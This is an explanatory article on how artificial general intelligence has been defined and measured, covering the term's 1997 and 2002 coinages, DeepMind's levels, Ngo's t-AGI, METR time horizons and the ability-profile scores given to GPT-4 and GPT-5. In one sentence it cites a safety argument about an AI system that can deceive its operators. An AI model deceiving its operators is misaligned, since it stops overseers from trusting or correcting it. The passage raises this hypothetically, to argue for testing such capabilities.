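# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the place of learning in them

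## The term AGI and the ways its definitions differ

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence is not confined to particular tasks. Most people who use the term have something like a human being in mind. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says the term commonly means a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build one.

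People have used the term AGI for a machine that performs like an average adult, one that can do most paid work, one that earns a certain sum of money, and one that learns unfamiliar tasks quickly. A single system can meet some of these definitions and fail others, so whether it counts as AGI often depends on which definition is used.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of artificial general intelligence is older than the term. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence"; Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reproduces the passage. Three years later Herbert Simon, one of the first builders of AI programs, said that machines already existed that could think, learn and create, and that in a "visible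 future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes both statements, which mention learning but don't use the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

Some accounts nevertheless date the term AGI to the mid-twentieth century, including the review article *Embodied Intelligence* (2025), which places the "introduction" of AGI then. That date is right for the goal and roughly right for the term "artificial intelligence". The Oxford English Dictionary's first citation for "artificial intelligence" is the Dartmouth proposal, and Fred Shapiro's *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reports an earlier use in a trade magazine from January 1947. But the date is wrong for the term "artificial general intelligence", whose earliest documented use is from 1997.

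Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference. He argued that factories able to copy themselves, and machines able to run them without people, would destabilise any standoff between equal powers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They "can acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and people could use them for nearly any industrial or military task that would otherwise take a human mind. He did not require consciousness or a design modelled on the brain. He cared about whether the systems could replace people in jobs ranging from organising a mine to piloting an airplane or planning a battle.

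Gubrud's definition includes learning, since it uses the verb "acquire", but he left open when the learning has to happen. He also noted that people could copy such a machine, software included, "without a 20-year educational process". A copy that inherited its general knowledge from an original and never learned anything itself would presumably be just as useful to the military. Whether it would meet his definition depends on how strictly one interprets the word "can".

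Gubrud's paper seems to have had no influence on the people who made the term common. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. His former employee Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but the main alternative, "strong AI", implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair to Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer. Philosophers, following John Searle, already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General" also appealed because it recalled the "g factor", psychologists' name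 for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Goertzel and Pennachin, the editors of *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), believed that the name was new and wrote of their field, "in this book we christen it". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later and has credited him since. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits the coinage jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, all contributors to Goertzel and Pennachin's book. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, and others date it to 2006 or 2007. Dictionary.com dates the first recorded use of *artificial general intelligence* to 2005–10, which is at least eight years too late. The documents indicate that Gubrud used the term in 1997, that Legg proposed it again around 2002, apparently without knowing of Gubrud, and that Goertzel and his colleagues spread it through the book, a 2006 workshop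 and a conference series.

Researchers wanted a new term because the meaning of "AI" had shifted. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, recounts how mainstream AI turned in the 1970s and 1980s from general-purpose systems to solutions for particular problems. To many AGI researchers, he writes, "AGI" is the original "AI" with a letter added to set it apart. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a similar account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* She says the term caught on among people who felt that colleagues were training computers to master single games and losing sight of the larger goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term a pejorative that divided the field into those doing meaningful work and everyone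 else, although many of the "narrow" projects later helped the whole field.

### A chess program and a person who can take up chess

The term AGI was coined to contrast with narrow AI, which means a system competent only within a limited or fixed set of tasks. A chess program is the usual example, and it can be used to explain most of the vocabulary in this subject.

A company might build a chess program around a neural network, whose play depends on millions of numbers called weights. During training, the program plays against itself repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour play that led to wins. When the program plays well enough, the company stops training and sells it. The program is then a frozen model, because its weights stay the same however many games customers play. It can be compared with a woman who has never played chess but could learn.

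Skill is the level of performance on a given task at a given time. Learning is a change in a system, lasting or temporary, that comes from experience and improves later performance. Suppose a trained chess program and a woman who has never played are compared over two months. At first the program has great chess skill and the woman has none. After two months at a chess club, she plays a passable game. The program plays exactly as it did before and, barring some randomness in its choice of moves, will lose to the same trap again. It did learn during training, but that took millions of games, while she needed perhaps a hundred to become passable. Learning efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience.

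The comparison is not quite fair to the program, because she arrived at the club already knowing what a rule is, what an opponent wants and why one might give something up now to gain more later. Knowledge or assumptions like these, which a system has before it starts a task, are called its priors, and a count of games played leaves them out.

Generalisation means performing well in situations that differ from those met in training. The program does generalise, since most games soon reach a position that nobody has ever played, and it handles those positions superbly. But if the chess federation changed the rules so that bishops could no longer capture, the woman would adjust by her third game. The program's weights would still reflect the bishop's old value, and its engineers would have to change the code and train it again. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, treats this as typical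 of narrow AI. When the context or specification changes a little, humans must reprogram or reconfigure the system before it performs as well as it did. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* locates the missing intelligence in the programmer, which in this example means the engineers who adapt the program to the new rule.

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on vast quantities of text. The resulting model can play some chess, draft a contract and find a bug in code, all with frozen weights. It can also improve within a single conversation through in-context learning, which changes none of its weights. For example, it may do better on an unfamiliar puzzle after seeing a few worked examples. However, in-context learning does not carry that improvement into a later conversation with somebody else. A person who has learned chess can take up bridge a year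 later without forgetting how to play chess. This ability to acquire new knowledge and skills over time while keeping the old ones is called continual learning.

Goertzel considered the language models of 2023 to be narrow AI that did not look narrow, because they covered a wider range of tasks than any one person does. He preferred to call them "closed-scope". Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a self-published monograph with little authority, clearly distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to new ones without human help. Kriuk argues that large models do the first almost entirely but the second only partly, since people still have to choose the prompt, the extra training and the documents the model may consult. An opponent could accept all of these observations and still reply that "general" only ever meant wide enough coverage, which is a disagreement about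 the definition rather than about what the models can do.

### What the definitions disagree about

Definitions of AGI differ most in what they measure. Capability-based definitions measure what a system can do, regardless of how it came to do it. Some require a high level of performance across many tasks, while others compare the system's profile of separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning, with a person's. Economic definitions measure the paid work a system can do or the money it can earn. The best-known example is in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Learning-based definitions measure how well a system acquires abilities it lacks. One example is AI researcher François Chollet's account of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

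A contrived example shows how definitions based on performance, economic value and learning can disagree about the same system. The system is a bundle of ten thousand frozen programs behind a single menu, one for each task that anyone is likely to want done. If the list is long enough, the bundle passes a test of performance and could earn a great deal of money. But it cannot learn, and it fails at any task outside the list.

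Wang finds the same split in the word "general", which people have read in four ways. A general system might solve all problems, though he knows of no AGI researcher who ever proposed that. It might solve all the problems that humans can solve, which is the popular reading and the one he thinks lies behind many current disputes about language models. It might solve all computable problems, which allows exact mathematics but describes idealised agents that no real computer can run. Or it might be able to *try* any problem that someone can represent to it, without guaranteed success. He and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that by AGI they meant a system with "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". The condition "given proper experience" changes what a test has to measure, because the woman now qualifies at chess before she has ever played, while the frozen program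 still qualifies only at chess.

Definitions of AGI as "human-level" also differ in their reference class, the humans to whom the machine is compared. One definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 starts at unskilled humans and rises to a system that outperforms all skilled humans. METR, for its own purposes, reserves "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work "at an expert level", including projects that take months. In chess, these standards would range from someone who barely knows the rules to a grandmaster. Nobody is an expert in most fields, so no human would meet METR's standard, and a machine that did would have broader expertise than any individual person.

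Goertzel objects to the term "human-level" for a different reason. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, so once a machine matches people at everything, it will be vastly superhuman at much of it. He suggests "human-capable" for a system that is at least as good as people in each major respect.

Early descriptions of general machine intelligence included physical tasks. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another of AI's founders, predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. According to Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer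 with an internet connection. The DeepMind scale and METR's definition both leave out physical work. This is defensible, since poor dexterity is a different failing from poor reasoning, but it also makes AGI easier to achieve, and a system called AGI in 2026 need not be able to do everything Minsky described.

Definitions also differ on whether a system must be able to do the work or must actually be doing it. Gubrud's word was "usable", and a machine can be usable without leaving the laboratory. Meredith Ringel Morris, lead author of the DeepMind proposal, likewise says that it relies on demonstrations of what a system can do. Measures such as $100 billion in profit or 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy, both of which METR lists among the definitions in circulation, also depend on customers, prices and laws. A highly capable system would fail them if its owner never released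 it, while a moderately useful one with a billion subscribers might reach the profit figure.

### What people use the definitions for

Researchers treat a definition of AGI as a goal, so it shapes what they build. Wang distinguishes projects that try to reproduce the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard practical problems, a set of mental functions, or a general principle of rationality. He argues that the best way to pursue one of these aims is usually a poor way to pursue the others. Two laboratories that both announce progress towards AGI may therefore be working towards different things.

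Forecasters need a definition of AGI to know what would prove them right. Minsky's list was at least specific enough to be proved wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. If so, two people can agree on what machines will be able to do and when, yet give dates for AGI that are years apart.

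Vague terms in a contract cost money. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to a profit figure, which can be checked against financial accounts but is not a measure of intelligence that psychologists would recognise.

The disagreement is a particular problem for lawmakers, because some government strategies and policies already refer to AGI, and the definition helps determine which systems a rule covers and who is responsible for what they do. Wang told Scientific American that a regulation fitting all the definitions at once is "simply impossible", so a legislator who uses the term has to choose one definition and write it into the text. Some researchers would abandon the term altogether.

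## Definitions by breadth and level of performance

In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for how far along a system is toward AGI, rather than a test of whether it is AGI. They reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI or something close to it, including the Turing test and OpenAI's Charter, and concluded that a good definition should follow six principles.

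The first principle is to judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not think like a person or be conscious. The second is to consider both generality and performance, because a model that attempts everything and often gets it wrong has made little progress. The third is to include cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not to require physical tasks. The fourth is to accept a demonstration as enough, even if the system is never released. The fifth is to test systems on tasks that people value in real life, even when those are awkward to score. The sixth is to define stages of progress, as engineers did for self-driving cars, instead of a single endpoint.

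The scale has two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The percentiles in the table refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
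|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks done by people |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
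| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

Level 4 used to be called "Virtuoso", and older summaries, such as the one in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), still use that name.

A general system gets its rating from the performance it reaches on most tasks, not from its best ones. If T is the set of tasks and q the share it has to pass, a system is at a given level when

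(tasks in T on which it reaches that level's percentile) ÷ (all tasks in T) ≥ q.

Morris and colleagues specify the percentiles, but not T or q. They expect q to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since individual people are bad at many things and still count as generally intelligent. They estimated that the language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. This made the models Level 1 overall, or "Emerging AGI".

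People who seemed to contradict each other about whether AGI existed were partly talking about different levels of this scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 already were AGI, which is correct for Level 1. Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Level 2. Morris and colleagues put the definition in OpenAI's Charter at about Level 4.

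Generality is divided much more coarsely than performance, into only two values, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, goes further and makes both generality and performance continuous. It estimates that GPT-4 outperformed about half of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20 per cent of cognitive tasks. This is clearer than saying "GPT-4 is not AGI", but the precision is illusory because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to calculate the percentage.

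### Whether a capability-based scale can require learning

The first and third principles seem to conflict. Morris and colleagues want to count capabilities, not processes, and learning looks like a process. Yet they call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality and mention it in the heading of their "General" column. They include it because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every use that somebody will find for it.

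The two commitments are compatible if testers treat learning as one more capability. They could have a system play twenty rounds of a newly invented card game and compare its last few rounds with its first few. A person can take the same test. The testers need not know whether the machine changed its weights or kept notes. Morris and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind, since they cite the success of transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, as evidence that AGI does not need human-like learning.

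The first principle does rule out any requirement about how a system acquired its abilities. Suppose two systems play the invented game equally well and improve at the same rate. One acquired its chess skill from a million practice games, while engineers wrote the other's chess program by hand. Under a capability-based definition, both systems must get the same rating.

It is less clear how much learning a system needs. If learning is one task among several hundred, a system can fail it and still pass the required share. Learning is a prerequisite only if failing it disqualifies a system whatever else it can do. Morris and colleagues leave open whether any task should have that status, although they name metacognitive tasks as candidates. Their examples don't settle this either. They placed ChatGPT and Llama 2 in the General column, although these were frozen models that could improve only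 within a conversation. But they also wrote that "acquiring the capability to learn new skills" might speed up progress to the next level, which suggests that the systems of 2023 lacked it. Perhaps in-context learning was enough for Level 1 and Level 2 requires something more. The paper is compatible with this reading but doesn't establish it, and a frozen model's place on the scale could depend on whether it is right.

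CeSIA argues on safety grounds for ignoring how a system acquired its abilities. If a system can deceive its operators, the danger is the same whether it acquired that ability through sophisticated learning or efficient memorisation. This argument is persuasive for abilities a system already has. However, a system that learns well may later acquire abilities it lacked when it was tested, so someone worried about safety has reason to test learning too, as a capability in its own right.

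### Ngo's t-AGI and the need to learn during long tasks

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) grades systems by how much time the human experts they are compared with are given. A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for each task. The system itself has no time limit.

A one-second AGI must beat experts at tasks like recognising objects in images, and a one-minute AGI at tasks like answering questions about a short text or looking up a fact. The tasks include sitting exams and diagnosing patients at one hour, reviewing scientific papers at one day, and founding a startup or making a scientific discovery at one month. A one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything, because people can nearly always break longer projects into smaller parts. Ngo thought in 2023 that existing systems were one-second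 AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. For superintelligence, he adds a second number, the number of people the system is compared with, and imagines a system that outdoes eight billion people working together for a year.

Ngo's definition doesn't mention learning, but his examples for longer values of t include it. The one-hour tasks include learning the rules of a new game, the one-day tasks include becoming proficient at a new game, and the one-month tasks include becoming proficient in a new field.

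A system can answer a question about a paragraph using only the paragraph and its existing knowledge, so it can do this with frozen weights and no memory of the attempt. By contrast, an engineer might need two weeks to fix a fault in a large piece of software. The first repair may expose a second fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what the first repair changed. Some of the information she needs doesn't exist when she starts, so she has to learn as she works, by trying things, remembering the results and changing what she does next. If she couldn't, she would have to start over each day.

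A task's length alone does not create this need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, contrasts debugging of this sort with solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems. The problems would take one person a thousand hours, but a thousand people could finish them in one hour, since no problem depends on the answer to another. METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

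Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a reply to Ngo. He had once spent a month or two on the early design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Nothing much like it existed on the internet. By the end, he could immediately list the consequences of using a weaker laser, even if nobody had raised the question before, because he had spent weeks building up concepts for that particular device. He expected language models to summarise 10,000-page books before long, a task that would also take a person a month, but he thought a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond" them without new algorithms.

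Ngo replied that t-AGI already covers this case, because designing the lidar is a one-month task and it is unfair to quiz a machine on the project that one expert happens to have been studying. He agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think. This seems right as a defence of the definition, but Byrnes's example shows that a person or model can do a one-minute task without learning during that minute only because the learning happened earlier, in the person's career or the model's training. The amount someone has to work out afresh matters more than the length of the task, and the time a human needs is an imperfect guide to that amount.

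Another reader objected to the one-year limit because becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. The reader imagined an AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones as they arose, so people would still have work that the AI couldn't do. Ngo's point about breaking projects into parts doesn't help much here, because giving twelve people a month of surgical training each wouldn't produce a surgeon.

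### What METR's time horizon measures

No one has measured t for any system, since that would require a fair sample of cognitive tasks. METR measures something narrower that is often mistaken for it. The organisation pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and generally takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of roughly this form:

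P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b log d))

Here d is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are numbers fitted to the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of d at which the predicted chance of success is one half, which happens when a = b log d. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5's chance of success still varied among tasks of similar length: on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

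A system with a two-hour horizon is not a two-hour AGI by Ngo's definition. That definition covers most cognitive tasks and requires the machine to beat most experts, while METR's agents have to complete tasks from three technical fields. METR's human participants are also new to each task, more like a freelancer on the first day than an employee who has known the code for years, so the measure leaves out much of the knowledge that people pick up on the job. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

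The measurements have also become less reliable as models improved. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In a post about modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on older ones. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, it reported that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators identified and treated suspect runs (METR, 2026).

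A larger revision followed in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that can be marked automatically is evidently not the same as progress on most cognitive tasks.

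Equal steps in human time also do not represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is at best weak evidence that tasks start to demand learning at about 30 minutes, because difficulty also rises with length below two minutes, where little learning can be going on.

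### Which humans to compare with

The choice of people matters even within METR's limited set of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how horizons would change if the recorded human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another. Horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could really be 52 minutes or more than four and a half hours. The rate at which horizons double barely changed in any version of the analysis, so this uncertainty matters less for the trend than for an AGI threshold, which concerns the level.

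The differences between people are far greater across all cognitive tasks. The average adult can't program or read an X-ray, so a machine that matches the average adult at these tasks may be useless at them. Ngo therefore compares machines with experts, and says that beating "most humans" at chess isn't well defined when most people have so little experience of it. But matching an expert in one field doesn't make a machine general. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than the world's best scientists but does nothing else.

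Combining breadth with a high level of performance gives a standard like METR's, expert performance on most tasks, which no individual human meets. Some definitions are stricter, such as one listed in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that requires a machine to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans.

No one person reaches even Level 2 on the DeepMind scale. For example, a nurse might be better at her job than most nurses, write well and keep her family's accounts, but be unable to translate Korean, draft a patent or debug a compiler. She is unskilled at most cognitive tasks, so the scale, taken literally, makes her an Emerging general intelligence, the same rating that ChatGPT received in 2023.

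People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes nearly all of them has presumably failed to capture it. It may instead measure expertise, or the combined knowledge of a society. It also misleads the public. People who hear that AGI means "human-level" and that today's machines fall short may not realise that they themselves also fall short, and will underestimate how close the machines have come.

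The reply is that a definition can have a purpose other than describing people. METR adopted its expert-level standard in a briefing about job losses, biological weapons and cyberattacks. The average adult cannot design a pathogen, so a machine with an average adult's knowledge of biology would not add much to the danger of biological weapons. An employer replacing a whole department needs both the accountant's skills and the lawyer's, even if no single employee had both. Morris and colleagues associate mass job displacement with Level 3, and suspect that the most extreme risks arise mainly at Levels 4 and 5.

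These are good reasons to set a high threshold, but not to call it "general intelligence" or "human-level". A government could call the systems it regulates "expert-level" without deciding whether a less expert machine is generally intelligent.

Testers could set a standard that most adults can meet, but that isn't trivial, by giving the person and the machine the same training before comparing them, so that each gets credit for what it can learn. A nurse who can't do payroll today could probably do it after a month's instruction, and the same is true of many other office tasks. A frozen system that cannot use the instruction would fail at any task it couldn't already do.

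### Who chooses the tasks

Developers who claim to have built an AGI usually choose the tests used to support the claim. Suppose an assessor sets ten tasks in each of ten fields, and a system passes every task in seven fields and none in the other three, scoring 70 per cent. If the developer then divides programming, one of the fields the system passes, into 210 small tasks instead of 10, the system passes 270 tasks out of 300, or 90 per cent, without having improved. Both results are consistent with the definition of Level 2, because it fixes neither the tasks nor the pass mark.

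Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Whoever makes those choices decides when a company can announce AGI, which affects share prices and regulation. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim, but those based on a profile of abilities or on skill acquisition did not. One person selected the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure it.

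The selection of benchmark tasks can be biased even if nobody cheats, because the tasks must be scorable, preferably by machine, and this favours work with clear instructions and a definite answer. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this objection to METR's chart and to the forecasts that rely on it. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His evidence comes from a couple of companies and reveals little about the rest of the economy, but it agrees with METR's own results on messy tasks.

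Morris and colleagues anticipated some of this. Instead of writing a benchmark themselves, they proposed a "living" one, to which testers keep adding tasks. A company can't tune its system to a task that doesn't exist yet, so new tasks limit selective testing and also test how well the system copes with novelty. But critics can be selective too. Morris and colleagues write that a critic can show that a system is not AGI at some level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and it can't. With enough effort, a critic will probably find such a task for any system, even though the pass mark is supposed to be below 100 per cent. Without an agreed q, neither the company nor the critic can show that the other has tested unfairly.

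An independent assessor could fix the task list and the pass mark before seeing the system and keep the test questions secret, but would still need some basis for choosing the tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare machines with people robustly enough. It therefore starts from a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities.

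## Definitions by a human ability profile

Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting mental tests by the abilities they draw on, and their results offer a list of tasks that neither an AI company nor its critics wrote. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds on that work. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped formulate the theory of human abilities that the paper uses.

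"A Definition of AGI" compares AI with one well-educated adult, not with the combined expertise of all educated people, so a nurse isn't disqualified by being unable to translate Korean or draft a patent. The definition leaves out physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. A score of 100 per cent signifies AGI and represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, rather than anyone with a college degree. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and an integral from a calculus course, so many well-educated adults would presumably score below 100 per cent.

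### The ten abilities

The theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll, or CHC, after three psychologists. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. CHC arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a path, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC, explicitly or implicitly.

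*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces McGrew's list of sixteen broad abilities, which includes smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical abilities and adapted the rest into a list of ten. They also split "long-term storage and retrieval", a single entry on McGrew's list, into two abilities. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with taking its structure from a source its proponents can't revise, but notes that they still choose the weights, how to adapt the tests and how to add up the results. This slightly overstates the structure's independence, because Hendrycks and colleagues also had some freedom in drawing up the ten abilities.

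Each ability carries ten points out of 100. The table gives one sample test for each and the points that the two models received.

| Ability | A sample test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
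| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; state facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
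| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The ten points are divided again among narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation.

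Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they let anyone grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. They recommend rewording questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This makes the definition harder to game than an ordinary benchmark. It also means that two graders can arrive at different totals for the same system, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. They also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures.

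Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Another seven came from reasoning and six from mathematics. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the same scores that November. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is not an estimate of what the best system would score today.

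### The zero for long-term memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as the capability "to continually learn new information". Four of its points are for associative memory, which means linking previously unconnected things, such as a face and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of a story, film or event, and three are for remembering something exactly. An assessor might ask the system who it met yesterday, how the user's draft novel ended, or what was on the grocery list.

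In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article by one of the definition's co-authors and an editor, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute the zero to developers freezing these models after training, so each new session starts afresh. A user can work around this by pasting last week's notes into the model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues call that a "capability contortion", a use of working memory to cover for missing long-term memory. It uses a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They similarly criticize models that look facts up in a database because they can't recall them reliably.

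This departs from the DeepMind principle of judging a system by what it can do and ignoring how. If a model with enough notes in its input correctly named yesterday's visitor, a purely capability-based test would have to give it credit. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for the underlying ability, so they have to decide which aids count as part of the system. Any memory tool for a language model raises the same question.

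The sample questions for storage mostly test whether a system retains new information after a delay, which is a modest kind of learning. Only a few involve learning how to do something, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. A system could probably pass most of them and still be unable to learn to play bridge. A zero for storage is therefore strong evidence that a system can't learn over time, but a ten is much weaker evidence that it learns as people do.

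The reasoning category also includes one point for adaptation, which tests learning with tasks like the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and has to work it out from being told only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation as well. Frozen weights don't explain this failure, because all the learning takes place within one session.

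Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, but they think continual learning requires a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja estimated a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030.

### How much a zero should cost

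The total is an arithmetic mean. If each ability has a score *s* between 0 and 100, then

A = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10

and for GPT-5

A = (90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57.

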